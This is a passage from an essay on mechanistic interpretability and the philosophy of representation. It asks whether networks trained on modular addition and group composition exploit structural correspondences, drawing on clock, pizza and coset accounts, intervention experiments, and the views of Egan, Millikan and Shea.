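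These rotations are an irreducible representation, meaning that they can't be split into smaller independent representations. They can't be split because no line through the centre stays in place under every rotation. Addition modulo 7 has three irreducible representations like this, which go around the circle once, twice or three times as the numbers run from 0 to 6, and a fourth that assigns 1 to every residue. Every other representation of the group by matrices of real numbers is a combination of these four. Each frequency in an adding network therefore corresponds to one of the irreducible representations of modular addition.

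### What the definition leaves out

The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every residue. It meets the definition because 1 × 1 = 1, whichever residues one adds, so even a network whose activations never changed would contain it. A faithful representation gives each member of the group its own matrix, which excludes the trivial one. But seven rotation matrices printed on a sheet of paper are also a faithful representation, even if nobody ever uses the sheet.

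The mathematician's function also runs in the opposite direction from Shea's. It maps residues to matrices, whereas Shea's maps vehicles to the things they stand for. Reversing a faithful representation gives a correspondence like Shea's, but reversing the trivial one does not, because its single matrix would have to stand for all seven residues.

Nothing in the definition refers to a user. It also doesn't single out a target in the world, since the same seven matrices also represent the rotations of a seven-sided coin and the steps forward through the days of the week. And it doesn't allow for inaccurate representations. A map with a mistake on it is still a map of the same town, but if someone alters the matrix for 5 and leaves the other six alone, the equation fails and the seven matrices no longer represent the group at all.

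Chughtai and colleagues note that their use of "representation" differs from the usual one in machine learning, where people typically mean whatever pattern of activations a network produces for an input. To show that the network also has representations in the philosopher's sense, one would have to show that some of its states behave like the matrices, that a later part of the network responds to the way those states combine, and that the network has a task at which it can fail. Ablations can help show that the states behave like the matrices. It is harder to establish that later parts respond to how the states combine, as a dispute about networks that rearrange objects illustrates.

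### Multiplying matrices or matching places

Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 128 neurons to combine rearrangements of five objects. These rearrangements form a group. One of its irreducible representations, the sign representation, assigns 1 to a rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, comes from treating the objects as a list of five numbers. Shuffling the list doesn't change its average, so we can describe each shuffle by its effect on the numbers' differences from the average, which takes a four-by-four matrix.

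They proposed that such networks work in three steps. The embeddings supply the entries of ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), the neurons multiply the two matrices, and the final weights score each candidate answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹). The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in a representation has a larger trace. With the rotation matrices for modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock's score, so the clock is a special case of their method.

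The sign and standard representations accounted for essentially all of the network's embeddings and for 84.8% of the variation in its scores. With a suitable change of coordinates, the researchers could also extract the matrix for the combined rearrangement from the neurons almost exactly. When they removed the standard representation's part of that matrix, the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing among the 120 answers.

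Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the networks use cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as all the rearrangements that leave card 4 in fourth place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset, such as all the rearrangements that put card 4 in first place. In the 128 networks they trained on five objects and the 100 they trained on six, over 99% of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group. Most neurons had nearly the same input for every rearrangement in a coset.

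One of their neurons helps to determine whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The rearrangement done first moves that object to some intermediate place. The rearrangement done second fills place 1 from some place, and the object arrives only if the two places are the same. Each place is assigned one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron receives the value of the place from one rearrangement and the negative of that place's value from the other. If the places match, the two inputs cancel and the neuron doesn't fire. If they don't match, the neuron fires for some pairs of places, and another neuron with the signs reversed fires for the rest. Together, the 25 combinations of starting place and final place identify the answer.

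Several interventions support this account. Swapping the embeddings of the two inputs cut accuracy to 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut it to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. Replacing the neurons' nonlinearity with an absolute value reduced the loss further, since each neuron could then detect every mismatch. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it is just the multiplication of 1s and −1s. They also found neurons for the ten symmetries of a pentagon that used one irreducible representation in some networks and another in others. The matrix account would treat these as different mechanisms, although the neurons behave the same way.

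Much of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices fits the coset account equally well. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a five-by-five grid, with a 1 in row 1, column 5 if the object in place 5 goes to place 1, and so on. The trace of this grid is the number of objects that stay put, and the trace of the standard representation is one less. A network that only counted the places where a candidate agrees with the right answer would therefore give scores that follow the traces of the standard representation. The facts that the coset neurons compute about the combined rearrangement are also the entries of its grid, so a researcher could recover the matrix for the result from neurons that never multiplied two matrices.

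The two accounts may therefore agree about the result but disagree about how the network reaches it, which is what matters for exploitation. If the neurons multiply matrices, the network relies on a correspondence between multiplying and combining, and the sizes of the matrix entries matter. If the neurons match places, the five values serve only as labels, and any five different numbers would do, in any order, provided that both inputs use the same ones. The neurons would still respond to a relation between two states, so the network wouldn't be a table with an entry for each of the 14,400 pairs, but the relation would only be that two labels match.

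Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains why both accounts seemed right. In the standard representation, the matrices permute five evenly spaced arrows. Each neuron's weights come from applying a matrix to one fixed arrow and measuring the result along one of those five. These weights belong to a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and take only five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, in a third of the time it takes to check every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

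### How universal the method is

Chughtai and colleagues asked whether networks trained on similar tasks converge on the same method. In all seven groups they examined, the networks used the same family of representations, but networks with different random starting weights used different members of the family, and different numbers of them. They called this weak universality. The coset results and the pizza algorithm then made even weak universality look doubtful.

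A proof by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, supports part of the original claim for every finite group. The proof concerns a network with one layer of neurons, trained on the complete table of combinations. With probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation and its mirror image, which turns the opposite way. When the representation consists of matrices, the neuron reduces each matrix to a single number by applying it to one direction and measuring the result along another, so no single neuron holds a whole matrix. Wu and colleagues found the same form.

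The theorem covers an approximation to training that is accurate while the network's outputs are small, and He and colleagues bound its error only over a limited time. The theorem doesn't guarantee right answers. They prove perfect accuracy only for an idealised, very wide network and for groups in which order doesn't matter, with some exceptions. In that case, the scores also favour the double of each input. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer 2 gets a bonus of 2, while 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) each get a bonus of 1. For the other groups they assume the accuracy and confirm it in experiments, including one on a group of 21 members. Their shorter account, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes clear that the general theorem doesn't establish an even spread of neurons over the available representations. The network also trains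 on every pair, so the proof doesn't explain how networks answer pairs they haven't seen.

It also doesn't settle the dispute over matrices and cosets. He and colleagues use neurons that square their input, and the square of a sum contains the product of its two terms, so their network multiplies by design. The networks that Stander and colleagues studied used ReLU, which doesn't compute products directly.

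McCracken and colleagues claim that networks trained on modular addition all learn the same method, if it is described abstractly enough. Modulo 66, a neuron that goes around the circle 11 times responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, which form a coset. Because 67 is prime, the only cosets modulo 67 are single numbers and the whole group. There the neuron responds to a set of numbers near one another on its circle, and its response weakens with distance. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one or more of these sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. Exact remainders can identify a number in a similar way. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 modulo 7 and 10 modulo 13. On this description, the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method.

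This may well correctly describe which answers each neuron favours, but it leaves out how the network combines two inputs, which we need to know to judge whether it exploits the correspondence. The approximate cosets do show a difference from the rearrangement networks. With a prime modulus, the neurons' responses fade with distance around the circle, so the numbers can't be mere labels that either match or don't.

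### Mathematical content and its gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary view is more demanding than one that stops at the mathematician's definition. She grants that computational theories attribute content. On her account, such a theory specifies a mathematical function that a mechanism computes and interprets the mechanism's states as the function's inputs and outputs. This mathematical content is essential to the theory. Any further claim about what the states represent, such as edges in a scene or the position of a hand, is a gloss that helps people see how the theory answers their original question, but the explanation doesn't depend on it.

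One of her examples is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which the visual system computes a particular function of the light intensities in an image. A mechanism in an ear could compute the same function of sound intensities. It would have the same mathematical content, but no one would describe it as detecting edges.

The view suits an adding network well, although Egan's own examples are not of this kind. Following the coordinates for 5 and 4 through the weights explains why the clock gives the highest score to 2. Adding that the coordinates are about five o'clock, or five apples, doesn't improve the explanation. Language models also give the view some support. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama uses the same neurons to work out six months after August as it uses for ordinary sums. A follower of Egan could say that the function stays the same and only the gloss changes from numbers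 to months.

The deflationist also has a mathematical argument. One can describe the same layer of the clock as adding angles, multiplying rotation matrices or adding residues modulo 7. These descriptions agree for every pair of inputs, by the definition of a group representation. The layer's behaviour therefore gives no reason to say that its states are about residues rather than angles, and the deflationist can use whichever description is convenient.

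A realist can reply that this explains the network's output but not its success. If an experimenter shuffles the clock's points among the number tokens, the later layers still multiply coordinates, but the network stops adding correctly. Any explanation of the difference has to mention how the points are paired with numbers. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski similarly explain the rat's success by the match between its map and the maze.

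The deflationist can reply by counting the embedding as part of the mechanism. The original and shuffled networks then compute different functions from tokens to tokens, and only the original computes addition. But tokens are labels, so a function on them is addition only if each token stands for its number, as "5" stands for 5. Egan can accept this. On her account, a computational theory may include facts about a mechanism's normal surroundings that explain why computing its function is useful there. She would deny only that these facts give the inner states any content beyond the mathematical.

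The realist's reply is therefore decisive against someone who thinks that the mathematician's definition is enough to explain a network's success, but not against Egan, who can accept every fact that the realist cites. She and the realist still disagree about whether the pairing of points with numbers amounts to content or only makes it convenient to talk about content. The realist's best argument is that the pairing doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The small network's training sums determine which number each token stands for, and a researcher who preferred another pairing would predict the wrong mistakes. The case of the months is harder for the realist, because Llama reaches 14 before it reaches February. If the state for 14 already represents a month, it represents a fourteenth month, which no calendar has. If it represents only a number, the deflationist can say that its content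 was mathematical all along.

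## Whether interventions show that the correspondence causes success

If an adding network succeeds because adding angles matches adding numbers, then the more this match is disrupted, the worse the network should add. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal definition of exploitation calls for this kind of result. To test for it, an experimenter has to move the points so that their angles no longer add up as the numbers do. Each number must still have its own point, because any method, including a lookup table, would fail if the numbers became hard to tell apart. The experimenter also has to leave the rest of the network unchanged and be able to vary the amount of disruption.

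Researchers have usually intervened on adding networks to find out whether some component matters. Most of these interventions remove a component without rearranging anything.

### Deleting frequencies from small networks

Nanda and colleagues wrote their network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, then deleted some of the waves. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the other waves were mostly noise.

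They ran a similar test one step earlier, on the MLP's activations. The final weights respond almost entirely to ten directions there, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

The tests show that the network depends on its circles, but not that it depends on where the points lie on them, because deleting a circle removes the points along with the relations between them. A lookup table indexed by each number's position on the circle would fail just as badly without it. Both tests also intervene after the MLP has combined the two numbers, so they delete the result of the addition and leave the relation between the two original points intact.

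Another of their tests bears more directly on that relation. They replaced each neuron's activation with only the part of its formula that depends on the total angle, the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), so that the neurons responded identically to every pair with the same sum. The loss fell by 77%, so the later weights do better without the other information the neurons carry about a pair, such as how far apart the two numbers are. This is good evidence that the network relies on the total, though it doesn't show how the neurons compute it.

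Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, deleted frequencies one after another from a recurrent network, which processes tokens one at a time and updates a single internal state after each. Rangamani had trained the network to add modulo 113 on 30% of the pairs, as Nanda and colleagues had done with a transformer, and it learned to use six frequencies. Each frequency has its own pair of components in the final matrix, so Rangamani could remove one there without disturbing the others.

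Removing any single frequency left the network at least 99.4% accurate. This is compatible with the transformer result, because the loss rises whenever the right answer's margin over the others shrinks, even if it still ranks first. Removing several frequencies harmed performance far more.

| Frequencies removed | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 4 | 100% |
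| 47, 29, 54 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 1 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0 | 0.885% |

The last figure is one in 113, the rate expected from guessing. This graded decline doesn't show that accuracy depends on how well the circles fit, because each remaining circle still matches addition modulo 113 as well as it did before. Removing circles shrinks the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. If the circles at frequencies 15 and 20 count equally, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong one scores 1.96, so a little noise in the weights is enough to reverse their order. Rangamani varied how many circles contribute to the scores, but the test requires varying how well each circle fits.

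Intervening on the embeddings, where the two numbers still have separate points, would be more useful. Rangamani found this difficult because a single component of the weights in the earlier layers often mixes two frequencies, so removing one frequency also weakens others.

### From memorizing to generalizing

Nanda and colleagues' transformer also lets us compare two methods in one network, because it memorized its training pairs before it learned the clock. Researchers call the late, sudden improvement on new pairs grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change from memorizing to the clock throughout training with two measures. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when the five key frequencies are removed from the scores. *Restricted loss* is the error when little besides those frequencies is left.

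Until about the 1,400th pass through the training pairs, excluded loss fell together with ordinary training loss, so the network was getting these pairs right without using the frequencies it would later rely on. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary losses on training and test pairs hardly changed. The network was coming to depend on the clock for answers it had already memorized. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the loss on test pairs dropped suddenly, and the total size of the weights also fell. Training penalised large weights, and the clock needs smaller weights than the memorized answers do, so training removed the memorized answers.

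The network did equally well on its roughly 3,800 training pairs before and after it used the clock. The clock made a difference only on pairs the network hadn't seen. That fits the idea that a structural correspondence gives a system one rule for all cases, which a list of stored answers can't provide.

It isn't a clean test, however, because training changed the embeddings, the neurons and the final weights together. Success on new pairs also stayed poor for thousands of passes while the clock was forming, presumably because the memorized answers still dominated the scores. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual explanation, a competition between a memorizing and a generalizing circuit that differ in how efficiently they use weights. Varma and colleagues used this account to predict "ungrokking", in which a network slips back from the general method to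 memorizing, and then confirmed it. An experimenter can therefore push a network in either direction, but only by continuing to train it, which again changes every part at once.

### Filtering waves in a language model

Zhou and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. They divided the waves in the model's activations into slow ones, with periods longer than about ten, and fast ones, which include the periods 10, 5 and 2. They then replaced the outputs of the attention layers, the MLPs or both with the nearest vectors that lacked one kind of wave.

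| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it got the last digit wrong and missed by less than 6. The slow waves evidently supply the rough size of the answer, and the fast ones determine which of the nearby numbers is correct.

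This is more specific than a drop in performance, and it is what we would expect from the geometry. But a model with separate detectors for last digits and rough sizes would make the same mistakes if it lost one kind of detector. The filters show what information each group of waves carries, but not whether the model combines two numbers by adding angles or by looking up stored responses.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at mistakes in models they hadn't altered. With a few worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as were 73% of Phi-2's and all of those made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose activations aren't public. They take this as a sign that these models rely on the same waves. But forgetting to carry a one in column addition also gives an answer that is off by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this explanation for GPT-J. They found that the last digits added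 up to more than 10 no more often when the answer was 10 too small than when the model made other errors, so forgotten carries don't seem to be the cause. They suspect that the model goes wrong in turning the helix for the sum into an answer.

Zhou and colleagues' most suggestive result comes from training GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million weights, in two ways. When they trained it from random starting weights, it reached only 53.95% accuracy on new sums. When they gave it a trained model's embeddings, kept those fixed and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. Every number had its own vector in both cases, so the difference lay in how the vectors were arranged.

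That comes close to the test, but the later layers could adapt to whichever embeddings they got. The result shows that a good arrangement makes addition easier to learn, but not that disturbing the arrangement would make a finished network fail. A trained model's embeddings also contain much more than circles, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test which part helped.

### Patching in a fitted helix

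Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the helix they had fitted contains what GPT-J uses to add. They replaced the first number's activation with either the real activation from a run on the right sum or an approximation calculated from a formula. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, used only sums the model could already do, and reported the layer where each replacement worked best.

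| Replacement for the first number | Rise in the right logit, addition | Rise in the right logit, subtracting 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 7.45 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 |

On addition, the nine-term helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real activation. The nine principal components, which don't assume any shape, achieve 73%, and the nine-term polynomial does much worse. This suggests that the later layers depend on features that change quickly from one number to the next, which a smooth curve like the polynomial blurs. The helix's line adds little to the effect of its circles.

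A high score here means that the helix preserves whatever the later layers need in order to treat the number as 37. Finding the row for 37 in an addition table would require the same thing. Patching a good copy of the right point into the network leaves the relations between points intact, so it can't show what would happen if they were disturbed.

The paper's deletion test has the same weakness as deleting frequencies. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from the activation for the first number, performance fell about as much as when they removed the whole activation. So the helix is necessary, but deleting it also left the model without a usable point for the number.

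The researchers also fitted a helix after scrambling the order of the numbers, so that the formula for 37 might have to describe the activation for 81. Patching in this helix had no useful effect. The scrambling changed only the researchers' formula and left GPT-J's own points where they were. A formula with so few terms can't fit a hundred points in random order, so it gives nearly the same vector for every number, close to the average of them all, and patching in that vector removes the number's identity. The test rules out the worry that a helix would fit anything, which was its purpose. It doesn't show how GPT-J would add if its numbers were in the wrong places on a real helix, so it can't replace the missing experiment, although the scrambled geometry and loss of performance make the two easy to confuse.

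### Strong waves without readable residues

A spectrum alone is weaker evidence than a deletion experiment. In the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, a probe could not identify the last digit despite a strong wave at period 10. They also proved that the wave is necessary for a simple probe to succeed but not sufficient, however strong it is.

Two-digit numbers illustrate the construction in their proof. Suppose a network stores each number as a single quantity, its last digit plus 0.01 times its tens digit. Then 37 becomes 7.03 and 47 becomes 7.04, and all the numbers ending in 7 sit together. If the factor is 1.01 instead, 28, 37 and 46 become 10.02, 10.03 and 10.04. Each number still has its own value, and numbers ending in 7 are still one unit above those ending in 6 on average, so the wave at period 10 is exactly as strong. But the numbers ending in 7 are now scattered among the others,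 and no simple readout could pick them out. The measured separation between the ten last-digit groups was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

A structural correspondence has to hold between individual numbers and their points. A spectrum only shows that it holds between averages.

Fu and colleagues also altered a transformer's training text to trace how the better arrangement arises. With ordinary text, the probe's score for the last digit was 85 out of 100. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with those from another passage, the score fell to 28.8. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred, the probe did no better than guessing. The waves at periods 2, 5 and 10 were still present after both changes.

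They then trained two of these transformers further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The one trained on ordinary text learned markedly faster than the one trained on random numbers. This resembles the result with borrowed embeddings and has the same limits. The two networks differ in everything the first had learned from text, and the comparison measures how quickly they learn to add, not what they rely on afterwards.

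The training task can also shape the geometry. In transformers trained only to add six-digit numbers in base ten, probes could read residues modulo 2, 5 and 10. In base fifteen, they could read residues modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base sixteen, the waves appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance. Training on a different task thus changes the vehicles too, so it can't show what happens when the same vehicle is used for a different task.

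### Moving the points by degrees

A better experiment would keep the trained weights fixed and rotate the points for the two numbers in a sum by controlled amounts. In the clock with modulus 7, one step around the circle is 51.4 degrees. Rotating the point for 5 by 0.3 of a step puts it where 5.3 would be, which is still closer to 5 than to any other number. The clock then adds the altered angles and gives the right answer as long as the two rotations together shift the total by less than half a step.

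If the turns are random and independent, and follow a bell curve whose standard deviation the experimenter chooses, one can calculate how quickly accuracy should fall for an ideal clock and for a lookup table. The lookup table treats each point as the nearest number and retrieves the stored answer for that pair.

| Standard deviation of each turn, in steps | Clock | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
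| 0.25 | 84% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 28% | 27% |

Accuracy falls as the points move, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account predicts. The decline isn't linear, and there is no reason it should be. Small errors do no harm because there are only seven possible answers. When a task requires finer distinctions, even a tiny mismatch can ruin accuracy. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number activations that accounted for 99.7% of the variation. Adding two numbers by their positions along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

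The table also shows that random turns don't distinguish the two methods well. A graded decline would be evidence that the network needs its points in the right places, but a lookup table needs that too. The experimenter can distinguish the methods better by choosing the directions of the turns. In the clock, turns in opposite directions cancel and turns in the same direction add up, whereas in the lookup table each point counts separately. For 5 + 4, whose right answer is 2, the predictions are as follows.

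| Turn of 5 | Turn of 4 | Clock's answer | Lookup table's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| +0.3 | −0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| +0.6 | +0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| +0.6 | −0.6 | 2 | 2 |

If a network's errors followed the clock's column, that would be strong evidence that it uses the relation between the two points. In a network with several circles, the experimenter would have to turn each circle by an angle proportional to its frequency, as if the number were 5.3. Otherwise the circles would support different answers, and the network might fail for that reason alone.

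The other half of the experiment keeps the vehicles fixed and alters the task by changing which number each token stands for. In the network that adds modulo 113, swapping the names of two numbers in the questions would leave about 96.5% of the sums right. Giving ten numbers one another's names would leave about 83% right, and doing this to fifty, just over 30%. Moving the points to match the new names should then restore the lost accuracy. A lookup table would lose and regain accuracy in the same way, so the renaming test is not enough without the turning test.

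### Turning the circle of weekdays

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations around circles that represent days and months rather than numbers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each possible answer at layer 28, fitted a smooth loop through the seven averages, and moved the model's activation along the loop in 50 small steps. The model's most probable answer passed through the days in order. When they moved the activation in a straight line across the loop instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The outputs also strayed less from those the model normally produces when the activation followed the loop, scoring 0.34 against 0.93 for the straight line. For months the scores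 were 0.36 and 1.09. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar contrast for activations that encode a model's expectations about a range of numbers.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental", but their evidence supports this only for the last stage of the computation. The loop contains answers, and it is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model. By then the addition is over, and the remaining layers only have to turn one point into a word. Wurgaft and colleagues also measured whether the outputs looked natural, and an output can look natural even when the sum is wrong.

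Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, got a different result by intervening at an early layer. They used ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and moved the activation for the day around a similar loop at layer 2. Equal steps changed the model's later activations and outputs only a little near each weekday and a lot between weekdays. The same movement at layer 28 had a smoother effect. They also tested whether positions between two days represent the time of day. Clock times shifted the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and moving a point halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

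If number circles behave in the same way, small turns at an early layer will do almost nothing, as they do in a lookup table. The network could still be using the clock method, though, if it first moves each point back to the nearest number and then adds the angles. The turns therefore have to come after any such correction, just before the layers that combine the two numbers. According to Feucht and colleagues, the MLP at layer 18 combines them in Llama-3.1-8B. The circles to turn are the ones for numbers, since the model uses those even when the question is about months.

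## Whether content changes when a different algorithm reads the same circle

Rotating the points on a network's circles could show that the network adds by using a relation between the points, but it couldn't show which relation. A pizza network would make the same errors as a clock network under every rotation, because twice the midpoint's angle always equals the sum of the two angles. So two networks could place the numbers from 0 to 6 on the same seven points, give the same answers and still use the points differently. Whether the points represent the same things in both networks depends on how far the user of a representation determines its content. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks the user largely determines it.

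### Millikan's bees

On Millikan's theory, a representation stands between two cooperating parts of a system, a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. Its content is what had to be true of the world for the consumer's response to work in the past cases where it helped the system survive and reproduce. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, illustrates this with honeybees. Suppose bees that watch a dance of three waggles fly 100 metres before searching for nectar. This helped their ancestors when there was nectar 100 metres away, so three waggles represent nectar at 100 metres.

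Shea then imagines bees with the same dances and different responses.

| Waggles | Distance flown, first rule | Distance flown, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under the first rule, the distance is always 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The second rule has no pattern. But if the watching bees followed the second rule, and the dancers matched their waggles to it often enough, three waggles would represent nectar at 60 metres. The content of the dances would differ even though the dances themselves were the same.

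Millikan also requires the representations in a system to correspond in structure to what they represent, and she sometimes treats this correspondence as the basis of representation. Shea argues that the requirement adds nothing to her theory, because some correspondence always exists and the consumer's responses determine which one matters, even if it is as arbitrary as the second rule. Systematic rules do have an advantage, because they extend to new cases. A dance at 84 degrees to the vertical has a content even if no bee has ever danced at that angle, because the bees follow one general rule for every angle. A list of separate responses would give no content to a dance that isn't on it. Clock and pizza networks share this advantage over a lookup table.

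### Two consumers for one circle

Millikan did not write about these networks, but we can apply her theory to them if we suppose for now that training can fill the role that evolution has in it. The embedding table is then the producer, the later layers are the consumer, and a response works if the network gives the right sum.

Some changes to the algorithm that reads the circle change what its points represent. In a clock with modulus 7 and one turn around the circle, the points at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees represent 5 and 4, and the network answers 2. A clock whose circle makes five turns uses the same seven points, but those two represent 1 and 5, and the network answers 6. Both algorithms add the angles and get 102.9 degrees. They differ only in which answer the final matrix assigns to that direction.

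By contrast, a clock and a pizza with the same number of turns reach the same answers by different algorithms. Given the points at 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, for example, both answer 2. Across all the points that can be paired with the first, each network's answers are right only if the first point stands for 5. On Millikan's theory, then, that point has the same content in both networks, even though their consumers use it differently.

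The midpoint doesn't change this verdict, although the clock has nothing like it. The midpoint's distance from the centre carries information about how far apart the two numbers are (0.90 for 5 and 4, 0.22 for 6 and 3). But the later layers don't need that information to add correctly, and a midpoint near the centre only reduces the right answer's lead. The later layers also treat midpoints on opposite sides of the centre alike. Shea notes that a theory of content can give different vehicles the same content, and this seems to be such a case. The pizza's response to a midpoint works only if the two numbers add up to 2, and the same is true of the clock's response to its point for the sum.

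Someone who thinks the content differs could appeal to representations that the system never produces. As Shea reads Millikan, the rule for bees covers possible dances as well as actual ones. Suppose an experimenter moves the point for 6 twice as far from the centre without changing its angle, and asks both networks for 6 + 3. The clock still answers 2, because the stretch doubles both coordinates of the result and so doesn't change its direction. In the pizza, the midpoint moves towards the stretched point, from 231.4 to 287.0 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 214.1 degrees, and the pizza answers 4. One could conclude that 6 is a direction for the clock and an exact position for the pizza.

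That seems to be a difference in the vehicles and not in what they represent. It concerns which features of an activation the later layers respond to, and no training sum depended on how they responded to a stretched point. But the example does show that the two networks are sensitive to different relations. The clock is sensitive to the total of the two angles, and the pizza to the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. Two pairs of points on the circle have the same total exactly when their midpoints lie on the same line, so both relations correspond to the same fact about the residues. This equivalence can fail only when a point leaves the circle.

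Shea's conditions for exploitation require an algorithm that runs on the relation between the vehicles, so the two networks reach the same target by exploiting different relations. This seems the best description of an ideal clock and an ideal pizza, but it is disputed whether any real pair of networks fits it.

### Two measures

Zhong and colleagues introduced two measures for sorting trained networks into clocks and pizzas. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to the two input numbers' embeddings affect a candidate answer's score. For each number, one finds the direction in which moving its embedding would raise the score fastest. The measure is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, averaged over many combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer.

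In the pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so moving either one has the same effect and the measure is 1. In the clock, the network multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other, so the best direction to move one point depends on the other's position. On an ideal clock's circle, the cosine between the two best directions is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) for any candidate. With modulus 7, this is 0.62 for 5 and 4 and −0.90 for 6 and 3, and it averages zero over all pairs. Zhong and colleagues got 99.37% for a network with fixed attention and 33.36% for one with ordinary attention. The second figure is far below a pizza's but well above zero, so their example of a clock may not be pure.

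Distance irrelevance uses only the scores of right answers. It is the average variation in those scores among pairs with the same difference between *a* and *b*, divided by the variation over all pairs. It would be 0 if the difference alone fixed the score, as in an ideal pizza, and close to 1 if the difference hardly mattered. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues put typical pizzas below 0.4 and typical clocks above it.

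Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with an adjustable amount of attention, from fixed equal weights to ordinary attention. Networks with little attention tended to use the pizza algorithm, shifting to the clock algorithm as attention increased. The shift occurred at higher attention levels in wider networks, which they suggest is because extra width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. The comparison leaves out most of the networks they trained. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that learned the task had circular embeddings by their criterion, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

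Gradient symmetricity comes closer to the philosophical question than distance irrelevance does, because it measures how the later layers respond when the points move. Distance irrelevance measures a pattern in the scores. Zhong and colleagues define a pizza by this pattern, whatever circuit produces it, because they prove that any function that treats the two numbers alike and only adds their cosines and sines must contain the factor cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2). But many circuits can produce the same pattern, so a definition by scores doesn't by itself identify the relation that a network exploits.

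### One template for both

McCracken and colleagues accept that networks differ in their details but deny that these differences amount to different algorithms. They model a neuron's input, before the nonlinearity, as a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency, and call such a neuron a simple neuron. It responds most strongly when *a* is near one position on its circle and *b* is near another, and it raises the scores of answers near the sum of those two positions.

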